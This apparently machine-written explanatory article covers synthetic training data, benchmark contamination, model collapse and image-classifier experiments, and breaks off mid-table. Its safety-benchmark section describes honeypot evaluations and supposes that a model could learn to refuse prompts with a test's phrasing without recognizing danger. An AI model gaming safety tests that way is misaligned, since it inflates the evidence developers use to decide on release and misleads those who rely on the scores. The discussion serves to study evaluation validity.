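# Synthetic training data from generative models and the validity of benchmarks

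## Synthetic training data and what a benchmark score claims

Synthetic training data consists of examples that a generative model has produced, rather than examples that people have collected from the world. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and to support claims about what a model can do or will refuse to do. A generator that can produce useful new training examples can also produce examples that closely resemble the test items, whether or not anyone intends it. If a model's score rises after training on such data, the increase may reflect a better model, familiarity with the test, or both.

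*Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual reasons for making data artificially: real examples are scarce, expensive to collect and label, and sometimes private, as medical records are. The paper's definition of synthetic data also includes the output of simulations and hand-written algorithms, but examples made by generative models cause most of the trouble for benchmarks.

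### Why a small training set gives a poor classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photos that show a cat, comments that express grief, or requests that are harmful. Developers assemble a training set of examples with the right answers (labels) attached, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Developers keep other labelled examples, the test set, out of training and use them afterwards to check how well the program does on examples it wasn't trained on.

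The program can match the labels for the wrong reasons. If all ten cat photos in a training set happen to show a sofa, detecting a sofa matches the labels as well as detecting a cat. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates the problem with two students. One memorizes the answers to old exams, and the other learns the patterns behind them. The memorizer scores 100% and the other student 90% when the exam reuses old questions, but only the second student can expect to keep her score when the questions are new.

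In symbols, a classifier $f$ has a training error, the average loss over the $n$ examples it trained on:

$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i, f(x_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the output for input $x_i$ is, given the true label $y_i$. Developers care about the generalization error, $R = E_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(x, y, f(x))]$, which is the expected loss over the population $P$ of cases that the classifier might be given. With the same model and fewer examples, a low training error becomes easier to reach by chance, and the gap between the two errors tends to widen, which is called overfitting. By the textbook's estimate, many important medical problems come with only a few thousand examples, and a rare disease with hundreds at best.

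### Altering an example and generating a new one

The older remedy is to alter existing examples. A developer can crop a cat photo, flip it or black out a square of it, and the label still holds. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Expanding Small-Scale Datasets with Guided Imagination* that such changes affect only the surface of an image and add no new content, so the benefit soon levels off as more copies are made. Their method converts a real photo into a list of numbers, changes those numbers slightly, and uses an image generator such as Stable Diffusion to draw the result. It produces cats in sitting postures that the original photo did not show, and cushions with new patterns.

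If a nudge goes too far, the picture labelled "cat" may no longer show one. Zhang and colleagues therefore steer the generator with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They favour pictures that CLIP still assigns to the right class but with less certainty, and they reward variety among pictures made from the same photo.

Text works similarly. An invented comment expressing embarrassment might read, "I waved at a stranger by mistake and wanted to vanish." Replacing "vanish" with "disappear", or translating the sentence into another language and back (back-translation), changes the wording but keeps the incident. In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) also asked GPT models for entirely new sentences expressing a given emotion. For embarrassment, the output described new incidents in new vocabulary, including a fall in front of a crowd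 and a text message sent to the boss instead of a friend. The prompts in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026), which compares such methods for text classifiers, differ in the same way. The paraphrasing prompt requires the model to preserve the original meaning and emotional tone exactly, while a generating prompt shows it a few examples of a category and requires a sentence that differs from all of them.

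GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, has only 75 examples of grief and 291 of embarrassment. Using this dataset, Radliński and colleagues found that paraphrasing and back-translating existing examples could match or beat generating new ones. Simply repeating the examples of the five rarest emotions three times over raised one classifier's average F1 score on those emotions from 0.21 to 0.33, though its average on the remaining emotions fell slightly. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms.) Repetition adds no new information and only gives the rare emotions more weight in training.

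The boundary between altering and generating text is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Sentences back-translated (translated into another language and back) with the translation service DeepL averaged 0.87 against their originals on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. Sentences back-translated with GPT-4-turbo averaged 0.15 and were more than twice as long as the originals, so the process was closer to generating new text than to altering the originals.

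### What a benchmark score estimates

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a simple procedure in which researchers split the data, allow anything on the training set, and rank the models on the test set. The ranking matters because, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), beating the best existing score is the main justification for a new method in machine learning.

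Suppose a model answers 320 of 400 test questions correctly. The 80% score matters as an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. If the 400 are a random draw from that wider population, the usual margin of error is about 4 points either way. This calculation assumes that the test items are independent of training. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a set of teaching notes, calls independence a "warranty", and without it the test error no longer estimates anything about the wider population.

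Contamination is the presence in training data of a benchmark's items or of material equivalent to them. It can inflate a model's score, and no one can detect it from the score alone. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60%, but a quarter of the test items have duplicates in the training data and the model gets all of those right. Its score will be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 70%, and the published margin of error will be no wider.

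An uncontaminated test can still mislead if its items represent the ability badly. Psychologists call how well a test measures what it is meant to measure its construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about what the test is meant to measure. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. They also found that 31.2% included items generated by a language model, so generated text now appears in test data as well as training data.

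### Exact duplicates, semantic duplicates and benchmark-adjacent data

Training data can be more or less similar to a test item. A school arithmetic benchmark might include this question: "A bakery packs 12 rolls in a box. It has baked 150 rolls. How many full boxes can it pack, and how many rolls are left over?" The answer is 12 boxes and 6 rolls.

| Kind of training example | Invented example | Relation to the test question |
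|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The bakery question word for word, perhaps with different line breaks | A model can recall the answer |
| Semantic duplicate | "A league puts 12 players on each team. If 150 players sign up, how many complete teams are there, and how many players have no team?" | Anyone who learns to solve it can solve the bakery question |
| Benchmark-adjacent | "Three classes of 20 pupils each need a 6-page handout. The printer has 400 sheets. How many remain?" | Same style and level, but the solution involves no division with a remainder |

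*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines the two kinds of duplicate. A training example is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, however different the wording. A more general problem with the same solution therefore also counts. In one pair that the researchers found, the benchmark item asks for a function to flatten a nested list (a list with other lists inside it). The training corpus contained a function that does the same thing in a different way, with different variable names and hardly a line in common. Software that searches for shared strings of text would find little to match in this pair.

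Spiesberger and colleagues also describe a subtler effect, shallow generalization, in which training on duplicates of some benchmark items improves performance on the benchmark's other items but not on related benchmarks. When this happens, the score remains inflated even after the duplicated items are removed.

Some developers now look for more than verbatim copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI agents that work through a computer's command line, reports comparing all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of meaning. Because it addresses duplication, benchmark-adjacent data would legitimately pass, and people disagree about whether that is a problem.

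### Improvement, inflation and the disputed ground between them

Inflation is the part of a score gain that does not appear on an independent test of the same ability. If extra training raises a model's score by 12 points on a benchmark and by 5 on a separately written test of the same skill, then roughly 5 points are improvement and 7 are inflation. The split is approximate because the second test may be harder or may measure something slightly different.

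What a benchmark score measures is less clear when a developer deliberately trains on the kind of task in the test. Suppose the benchmark consists of school word problems, and the developer has a generator write 100,000 new ones, none of them a duplicate. Liu and colleagues describe imitating a target benchmark's training or validation questions as a mainstream way to improve mathematical reasoning. MetaMath, one project they cite, rephrases questions from two well-known mathematics benchmarks and poses them backwards.

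Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practices "training on the test task" and say they are not malpractice. They treat them as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Models have to answer questions and follow instructions in use, so it is reasonable to train them to do so. Training on the test task also happens without anyone writing practice questions, for instance when developers choose a mixture of training data because it raises benchmark scores.

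"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" argues that when one model has trained far more than another on a benchmark's type of question, the gap between their scores partly reflects that training, which can mislead readers who compare them. In the paper's experiments, the lead of newer models over older ones shrank to statistical insignificance once every model had the same training on that type of question.

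Keeping training and test data far apart does not solve the problem either. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents improve with experience of business tasks, explains that a gain may reflect only the reuse of a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly. But if the training tasks are unrelated to the test, a failure to improve is uninformative, because the agent had nothing relevant to learn from. *GDPevo* spreads individual rules across five training tasks, recombines them in five test tasks, and records what should carry over.

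Much of the dispute is about what a score is taken to show. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but are more doubtful of it as a measure of logical reasoning. By the same logic, training on 100,000 practice problems is fair preparation if the claim is that the model solves problems like these. It undermines the claim that the model reasons well in general, unless the gain also appears on other reasoning tests.

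### Why safety scores are a special case

Some benchmarks test whether a model or its safeguards will prevent harm. A safety filter is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or acceptable, and its score is how often it labels them correctly. A honeypot evaluation stages an opportunity for a model to act harmfully and records whether it does. The desired answer is often a refusal or a restrained action. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a list of harmful ones, so testers need to include harmless requests as well. Because refusal is the right answer to so many different items, a model could also learn to refuse prompts with the test's characteristic phrasing without getting any better at recognizing danger.

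Developers run these tests before deployment and use the results as evidence when deciding whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. A customer who buys a coding assistant because of an inflated score will probably notice the problem within a week, but a filter with an inflated score looks fine until somebody gets past it. If a filter stops 98% of the attacks in a benchmark but only 80% of new ones, about 2,000 of 10,000 new attacks will get through, rather than the 200 its owner would expect from the benchmark.

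Safety scores are loose proxies even without any inflation. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only for risks that are already known and 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates, with no account of how severe a failure would be. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. On their figures, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. But requests for sexual content were over a hundred times more common in a collection of real conversations. By their formula, the unrefused requests come to about one in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a smaller product for sexual content, which does not follow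 from its own formula.)

Such scores are rarely formal certifications, in which an accredited body tests a product against a standard and takes responsibility for the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited comments until March 31, 2026 on voluntary draft guidance for benchmark evaluations. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

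California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. According to a legal summary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws regulate who may conduct an audit, with compulsory registration from 2029, but do not require any developer to obtain one. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, which quotes one of the sponsors telling reporters that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", therefore overstates the result in its headline.

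A federal programme that NIST began in July 2026 protects the independence of the test by keeping the test data where developers cannot reach it, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that handle images and text in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so a good result does not show whether a chatbot will refuse a dangerous request.

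## Theory: what generated samples can add to a small training set

Suppose a hospital has 20 scans of a rare disease. Its engineers train an image generator only on those scans, then use it to generate 20,000 more. Each new scan looks different, but everything in it comes from the 20 originals, the generator's design and random numbers. Without running an experiment, statisticians can say a fair amount about whether the extra scans should help a classifier.

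### The data processing inequality

Let $X$ stand for the facts about the disease that a classifier needs, $D$ for the real sample, and $Z$ for whatever someone computes from the sample, such as the generated scans. Mutual information, written $I(X;D)$, measures how much knowing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. The data processing inequality, which Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply to synthetic data, rules out any increase in this quantity through computation alone:

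$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

The proof calculates the total information about $X$ in the sample $D$ and the scans $Z$ in two ways. The sample provides $I(X;D)$, and the scans add nothing to it, since $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $D$. The scans provide $I(X;Z)$, and the sample may add more. The two totals are equal, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;D)$. The generator's random numbers don't change this result, because they are independent of the disease.

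The inequality limits information, but generated scans may still improve accuracy. A training algorithm rarely extracts everything that 20 scans contain, and it may be able to use the same information better in generated scans. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, found a gain of this sort in computational chemistry. They trained a diffusion model (the type of generator behind most image tools) on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion. Statistics computed from its output were about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of direct simulation. The comparison used a single training trajectory, so the gain could differ for another.

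Huang and colleagues also prove that if an estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, no amount of generated data can reduce its variance below the minimum that the real data allow. The gain must therefore come from accepting some bias in return for less random error. The generator smooths out chance patterns in the sample, which helps as long as it doesn't smooth away real features. In the paper's chemistry experiment, the error stopped falling once enough synthetic trajectories had been drawn.

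### Two sources of a gain

One source is outside data. Stable Diffusion, which Zhang and colleagues used to redraw cats and cushions, had already learned from a vast collection of web images. Li and colleagues write $S$ for any signal from outside the sample, and the limit on what a model can learn becomes:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

The added term is the information about $X$ that the signal provides beyond what is in the sample. $S$ can be something other than a pretrained generator. For example, if a generator writes computer programs and a test suite discards those that fail, the test suite adds information about which programs work, even though the generator wrote all of them.

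The other source is an assumption built into the generator. Suppose that 2% of adults are taller than 190 cm. A sample of 20 adults will probably contain none of them, so a raw count would estimate their share as zero. A generator that fits a bell curve to the same 20 heights will produce some very tall people, at about the right rate if heights follow a bell curve. The extra knowledge came from whoever chose the curve. If that choice was wrong, the generator will produce the wrong number of very tall people.

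### A worked example: estimating a mean

The value of either source depends on how much real data there is. Suppose researchers want the mean of a measurement in one hospital's patients. Individual measurements have variance 1, so the average of $n$ real ones has an expected squared error of $1/n$. A generator trained on other hospitals' records can produce unlimited measurements, but their mean is off by a fixed $b = 0.1$. Averaging enough of them removes the random noise but leaves a squared error of $b^2 = 0.01$.

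The researchers can give the real average a weight $w$ and the generated average the remaining $1-w$. The expected squared error is then:

$$E(w) = \frac{w^2}{n} + (1-w)^2 b^2$$

It is smallest when $w = b^2/(b^2 + 1/n)$.

| Real observations | Error, real data only | Error, generated data only | Best weight on real data | Error, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.0083 |
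| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.0017 |

With 20 real observations the mixture removes five-sixths of the error, and with 500 it removes one-sixth. Substituting the best weight into the formula shows why:

$$E_{\min} = \frac{1}{n + 1/b^2}$$

If the generator's mean is off by $b = 0.1$, unlimited samples from it are worth $1/b^2$, or 100, additional real observations, however many the researchers already have. A hundred extra patients would help a study of 20 far more than a study of 500. If the mean were off by 0.5 instead, unlimited samples would be worth only four extra patients.

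The best weight depends on the generator's bias $b$, which is unknown. Keeping the weight that suits 20 observations after collecting 500 would give an error of about 0.0070, three and a half times the error from ignoring the generator. Twenty observations are also too few to estimate $b$ reliably, because their average has a standard error of 0.22, more than twice the bias.

If the generator is instead fitted only to the hospital's own $n$ measurements and reproduces their average $\bar{x}$ exactly, the mixture is $w\bar{x} + (1-w)\bar{x}$. This equals $\bar{x}$ for every weight, so the error stays at $1/n$, which is again 0.05 at $n = 20$. The formula for $E(w)$ no longer applies, because it assumes that the generator's error is independent of the sample's. Here the two errors are the same, so averaging cannot cancel any of it.

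Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) analyse the same kind of mixture in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, first for means in many dimensions and then for trained models. They use "surrogate" for data from any cheaper source, including a generator. They show that simply pooling the two sets is risky, because as the amount of surrogate data grows it outweighs the real data, and the result becomes only as good as training on surrogates alone. With the best weight, though, the mixture always beats the real data alone, even when the surrogates come from an unrelated source.

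Jain and colleagues trace this surprising benefit to Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics by which pulling an average slightly towards an arbitrary point can improve it. In the hospital example, a generator whose mean was off by 10 would be worth a hundredth of a patient, provided the researchers knew to give it almost no weight. When estimating a mean, researchers can find a good enough weight from the data alone only in three or more dimensions. For trained models, Jain and colleagues try several weights and keep the one with the lowest error on a held-out part of the real data.

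They also propose a formula that predicts the test error of a trained model. Write $R_r(n)$ for the avoidable error after training on $n$ real examples, and $R_s(m)$ for the avoidable error on real cases after training on $m$ surrogates. The avoidable error of the mixture is then approximately:

$$(1-w)^2 R_s(\infty) + \left[(1-w)^2\left(R_s(m)-R_s(\infty)\right)^{1/\beta} + w^2 R_r(n)^{1/\beta}\right]^{\beta}$$

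The exponent $\beta$ describes how fast error falls with more data, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to the one for means. The first term is the permanent error from training on the wrong population. The formula fitted most of the paper's experiments well, but none of the surrogate sets in the experiments on real data came from a generative model. For instance, Rotten Tomatoes and Goodreads reviews supplemented IMDB film reviews, and data from male cancer patients supplemented data from female patients. The theory also assumes that the surrogates are independent of the real sample. A generator pretrained on other data can meet that condition, but one trained on the real sample cannot.

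### Error bounds for classifiers

Learning theory shows that the gap between training error and test error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, provided that those examples come from the same population as the test cases. *REAL-FAKE* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on that result and treats generating training data as a problem of matching the distribution of real data. If the match were perfect, ten times as many images would cut the upper bound on the gap by a factor of about three. The paper used Stable Diffusion, a generator already trained on a great deal of outside data.

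Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, deal with a generator that learns from the classifier's own training set and matches the population imperfectly. They measure the mismatch by total variation distance, $d_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With $m_S$ real and $m_G$ generated examples and a loss of at most $M$, their bound has this form, up to constants:

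$$\text{gap} \lesssim \frac{m_G}{m_S+m_G}\, M\, d_{TV} + (\text{terms that vanish as } m_G \text{ grows})$$

The proof assumes that the training algorithm is stable, so that replacing one example changes its losses only slightly. More generated data shrinks the later terms but does not reduce the mismatch, $d_{TV}$. Generated data can improve the rate at which the gap closes only if $d_{TV}$ falls faster than the gap would have closed without that data.

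Generated data does not make the error bound shrink faster in either of the two cases that Zheng and colleagues work out. The first case is a pair of bell-shaped clusters, with a generator that estimates their centres and spreads, and the second uses generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. With $m_S$ real examples, the bound for those networks shrinks as $(\log m_S/m_S)^{1/4}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{m_S}$ without generated data. At 10,000 real examples, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.17 with generated data and 0.01 without it.

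Generated data can still reduce the gap by a constant factor when the sample is small, and simulations by Zheng and colleagues are consistent with this. With ten real examples and up to 100 dimensions, adding generated points greatly narrowed the gap. With one dimension and 20 to 500 examples, adding none was always best or nearly so. However, the mathematics does not fully support their conclusion that augmentation is hopeless for large training sets. A worse upper bound means a weaker guarantee, but the true error may be far below the bound. They acknowledge that they have not shown their bounds to be tight.

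A narrower gap is also not quite what a developer wants, since a classifier can close the gap by doing worse on its training set. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, extend the analysis to excess risk, which is how far a classifier's error on the population exceeds the lowest error that any classifier of its type could reach. Each generator again sees only the classifier's training set. With $n$ real images, $r$ generated images per real one and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the two most informative terms of their bound are:

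$$\frac{2r}{1+r}\,M\,d_{TV} \quad \text{and} \quad M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+r)\,n}}$$

Adding generated images increases the first term and reduces the second. The other components are the stability of the training algorithm, how much the generator's output would change if one real image changed, and the remaining error on the training mixture.

The sum improves only if the generated distribution is very close to the real one. If 10,000 generated images are added to 10,000 real ones, and $M$, the logarithm and all the hidden constants are set to 1, the second term falls by about 0.003, so $d_{TV}$ would have to be below 0.003 for the sum to improve. At that distance, the best possible detector would correctly classify only 50.15% of images in an equal mix of real and generated ones. With 100 real images the figure would be 51.5%, but images from a generator trained on so few would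 probably be easier to detect.

No current generator seems likely to pass either test, yet generated images raised accuracy in some of Kua and Song's experiments and lowered it in others. They use the bound to explain trends, not as a numerical guarantee, because some of its terms, including the one for stability, are too loose or too hard to measure.

Their other theoretical result, which is simpler and firmer, is that generated data cannot improve a classifier by more than its existing excess risk. If a network trained on real images has an error of 10%, and the best network of that design would have 7%, then no training set, real or generated, can lower its error by more than 3 percentage points. The lowest achievable error is generally unknown, but the result explains why a classifier that is already accurate has little to gain.

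### Model collapse

So far the generator has been trained once, on real data. If each new generator is instead trained on the previous one's output, the models can get worse, which is called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described it in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and later in *Nature*. *Context Collapse* (2026), which includes a survey of the subject, summarizes their finding that rare events vanish from the output and the model's behaviour narrows.

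Developers usually most want to enlarge rare categories, but repeatedly training generators on generated samples can eliminate them. Suppose 1% of comments express grief, and a generator that copies the frequencies in its training set produces 100 comments. There is a 37% chance that none of them expresses grief, in which case a generator trained only on those 100 will never produce any that do. After ten rounds of training each new generator only on the previous one's 100 comments, the chance that grief has disappeared is over 80%.

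Li and colleagues saw a similar drift in an AI judge that they trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. The judge had to infer the standards for a good answer, with no fixed list to correct it. It accepted fewer answers after each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed. This result comes from unfinished work, and Li and colleagues give no figures for it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the earlier experiments mostly threw away the old data at each round, whereas in practice data accumulate. They compared the two policies mathematically for linear regression. Each round fits a line, uses it to generate new labels with fresh noise, and fits again. If $E_1$ is the error of the first model, then after $k$ rounds:

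$$E_{\text{replace}} = k\,E_1 \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = E_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1$$

After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original if each round's data replaces the previous data, and 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error approaches a limit of about 1.64 times the original. This is because noise from round $i$ affects only a fraction $1/i$ of the accumulated data, and its contribution to the error scales with the square of that fraction, so the total converges. Using a larger but entirely synthetic set each round slows the growth of the error but does not bound it.

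Results from experiments with neural networks were mostly consistent with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories, using stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the "real" data. Test error rose over successive rounds when newly generated stories replaced the earlier training data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. For a model that generated faces, adding the new samples to the earlier data only slowed the decline in quality. The later faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

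In the regression result, accumulating synthetic data limits the damage enough to avoid collapse, but the error never drops below $E_1$. The synthetic data therefore contribute nothing, as the data processing inequality would suggest.

Later work has extended and complicated the reassuring result. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in real data mitigates collapse for many classes of model, including kernel methods and some classifiers. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a mixed loop is safe only while the synthetic share in each round stays below a limit that depends on the task. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that even when a loop receives fresh real data every round, truncation, one of several sources of error in such models, is enough by itself to make the output drift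 from the real distribution.

*Context Collapse* describes the most alarming claim, a theorem called "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error can stop falling without growing indefinitely. In the hospital example, a fixed 0.1% share of generated measurements would leave a squared error of one part in 100 million, which is too small to notice, but the error in other problems may level off much higher. For a developer who enlarges a small training set once and keeps the real examples, a biased generator is a more immediate concern than collapse.

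### Outside knowledge and test items

The data processing inequality also applies when $X$ is the set of questions and answers in a held-out test set. If a generator learns only from the training set, its output cannot contain more information about the test set than the training set does. The generator may reproduce any test items duplicated in the training set, but it has no other access to the test.

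A generator trained on the web comes with no such assurance. Its training data may include the benchmark, and the term $I(X;S \mid D)$ covers knowledge of particular test items as well as general knowledge of cats or grief. Developers can keep the test out of their own training set and still receive reworded parts of it from the generator. Audits are needed to establish whether this happens in practice. The difficulty for theory is that the outside knowledge behind the largest gains also comes through the generator. In the image studies that Kua and Song review, real images retrieved from the generator's training data could match or beat the generated ones, which suggests that much of the benefit came from that data.

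Filtering generated examples can also leak information about the test into the training data, even if the generator never saw the benchmark. Li and colleagues list benchmark harnesses, the programs that run and score a benchmark, among the tools developers use for this filtering. If the harness scores candidates against the held-out items, each decision to keep or discard an example passes a little information about the test into the training data.

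Kua and Song's limit on gains does not cap a contaminated benchmark score, because the limit applies to population error, which such a score no longer measures. Suppose annotators mislabelled 5% of a benchmark's items at random. A classifier that labelled every item correctly would score about 95%, and one that scored 99% would have to have learned the annotators' mistakes.

Developers can close the first route by training the generator only on the classifier's own data, as Kua and Song do, but this also removes the outside knowledge. To keep that knowledge and still get a trustworthy score, they need test items that were written after the generator's training data were collected and that are not used in the filtering.

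## Experiments with image classifiers

Researchers who test generated images as training data mostly follow the same procedure. They train a classifier on a small set of real labelled images and measure its accuracy on held-out real images. They then add generated images to the training set, train a new classifier, and test it on the same held-out images. Repeating this with one, five or ten generated images per real image shows how the gain in accuracy depends on the number added. The test images usually come from the same benchmark as the real training images, so a gain shows better accuracy on unseen images from that benchmark, but not necessarily on photos from elsewhere.

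The size of the gain depends heavily on what the researchers compare the mixture with. A classifier trained without flipped or cropped photos is easy to beat. Some of the gain may also come from longer training. Developers often train for a fixed number of passes through the training set, so a classifier with eight generated images per real one gets nine times as many updates as one trained on the real images alone.

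### Guided imagination

Guided imagination is the name that Zhang and colleagues give to their method of nudging a photo's list of numbers and redrawing it. The method makes $K$ copies of the list $f$, one for each new picture, and every copy gets its own random stretch $z$ and shift $b$:

$$f' = \mathcal{P}_{f,\varepsilon}\big((1+z)f + b\big)$$

The operation $\mathcal{P}$ pulls back any number that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. The method then adjusts $z$ and $b$ to maximize the sum of an information score and a diversity score. The information score is:

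$$S_{\text{inf}} = s'_j + H(s') - H(s)$$

Here $s$ is the list of probabilities that CLIP, the image-and-text matching model, assigns to the class names for the original photo, and $s'$ is the same list for the altered photo. Class $j$ has the highest probability in $s$, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. The first term keeps the picture in its class, and the other two reward added uncertainty. The diversity score measures how far each altered list is from the average of all $K$ altered lists. Each finished picture gets the original photo's label.

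The formula keeps the new picture close to the class CLIP guessed for the original photo, which may not be the true label. This hardly matters for photos of cats. But on one of the medical datasets, abdominal CT scans, CLIP identifies only 7.7% of images correctly without further training, so the formula often keeps the new picture close to the wrong class. The method still helped there, though only by about 4 points.

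Zhang and colleagues expanded six small sets of natural images and three of medical images by factors of 5 to 30, and trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch on each version.

| Training data | Average accuracy, natural images (%) | Average accuracy, medical images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 30.9 | 68.2 |
| Expanded with RandAugment | 51.4 | 75.8 |
| Expanded with Stable Diffusion, no guidance | 54.3 | 79.3 |
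| Expanded with Stable Diffusion and guidance | 67.8 | 81.7 |
| None (CLIP used directly) | 62.1 | 23.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 36.9 points is relative to using no augmentation. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen stock transformations such as rotations and colour changes, achieves 20.5 of those points. The advantage over ordinary augmentation is still large, at 16.4 points on natural images and 5.9 on medical ones. On the datasets of cars and textures, a fivefold guided expansion beat a twentyfold expansion by any of the three ordinary methods. Zhang and colleagues estimate that generating 10,000 pictures takes two hours and costs about $40, compared with two weeks and $800 for human collection and labelling.

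CLIP recognized 85.4% of the pet photos without any training on them, while ResNet-50 reached 73.4% with the guided expansion. A developer with ordinary photos and enough computing power might therefore do better to use CLIP directly or fine-tune it. On a subset of CIFAR-100, a benchmark of tiny photos in 100 classes, CLIP reached 75.2% when fine-tuned on the original images and 79.4% when the generated ones were added. The case for guided imagination is stronger where CLIP does not work by itself, as on the medical images, or is too big for the device.

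Zhang and colleagues also found that resemblance to the real images did not predict usefulness. On the CIFAR-100 subset, RandAugment's images were much closer to the originals than the team's generated images were, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, the standard measure of similarity, where lower is closer) of 24 against 82. Yet RandAugment gave 46.7% accuracy, against 61.1% for the generated images. The team concedes that a classifier trained only on its generated images does worse than one trained on the same number of real ones.

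### Skin disease: a dose-response curve

Sagers, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Medical Image Classifiers with Synthetic Data from Latent Diffusion Models*, varied the amount of synthetic training data. They started with 3,699 photographs of nine skin conditions, including psoriasis and two skin cancers, and used Stable Diffusion to generate more. In some experiments, they generated whole images from a text prompt naming the disease. In others, they replaced the centre of a real photograph with generated content, or the centre and then the border.

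The dose-response experiment started with 16, 32 or 64 real images per condition and added 10, 25, 50 or 75 generated images for each real one. With 16 or 32 real images, adding ten generated images per real one raised accuracy by up to 13.3 percentage points. Adding more than ten sometimes raised accuracy further and sometimes didn't, and none of these further changes was statistically significant.

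The classifiers were poor even after this improvement. With 32 real images per condition, ordinary transformations and ten repainted images for each real one, accuracy reached 29.4%, compared with 11.1% for guessing among the nine conditions. Doubling the real images to 64 and generating none gave 26.3%, which is not reliably different. With 228 real images per condition, the effect of generated images ranged from a gain of 2.0 points to a loss of 2.2, depending on how Sagers and colleagues made them. In every case, the true effect could have been zero. The test set had only 360 images, which gives a single classifier's accuracy a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit at the higher doses.

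Leakage could also have contributed. The photographs came from two dermatology atlases, and Sagers and colleagues say they cannot rule out that Stable Diffusion was originally trained on the test images. A second collection, the Stanford Diverse Dermatology Images, provided a partial check because it became available only in November 2022 and required registration. Generated images raised accuracy at telling malignant from benign conditions there too, for example from 70.0% to 81.9% on medium skin tones, but only one comparison remained significant after correction for the number of tests. About 74% of the collection is benign, so if the test images had the same mix, a program that always answered "benign" would have done about as well as the classifiers did without generated images.

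### ImageNet without real photographs

Yuan and colleagues studied how well generated images could entirely replace real ones. Their benchmark was ImageNet-1K, with 1.3 million training photos in 1,000 classes, and their classifier was again ResNet-50.

| Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet-1K (%) |
|---|---|
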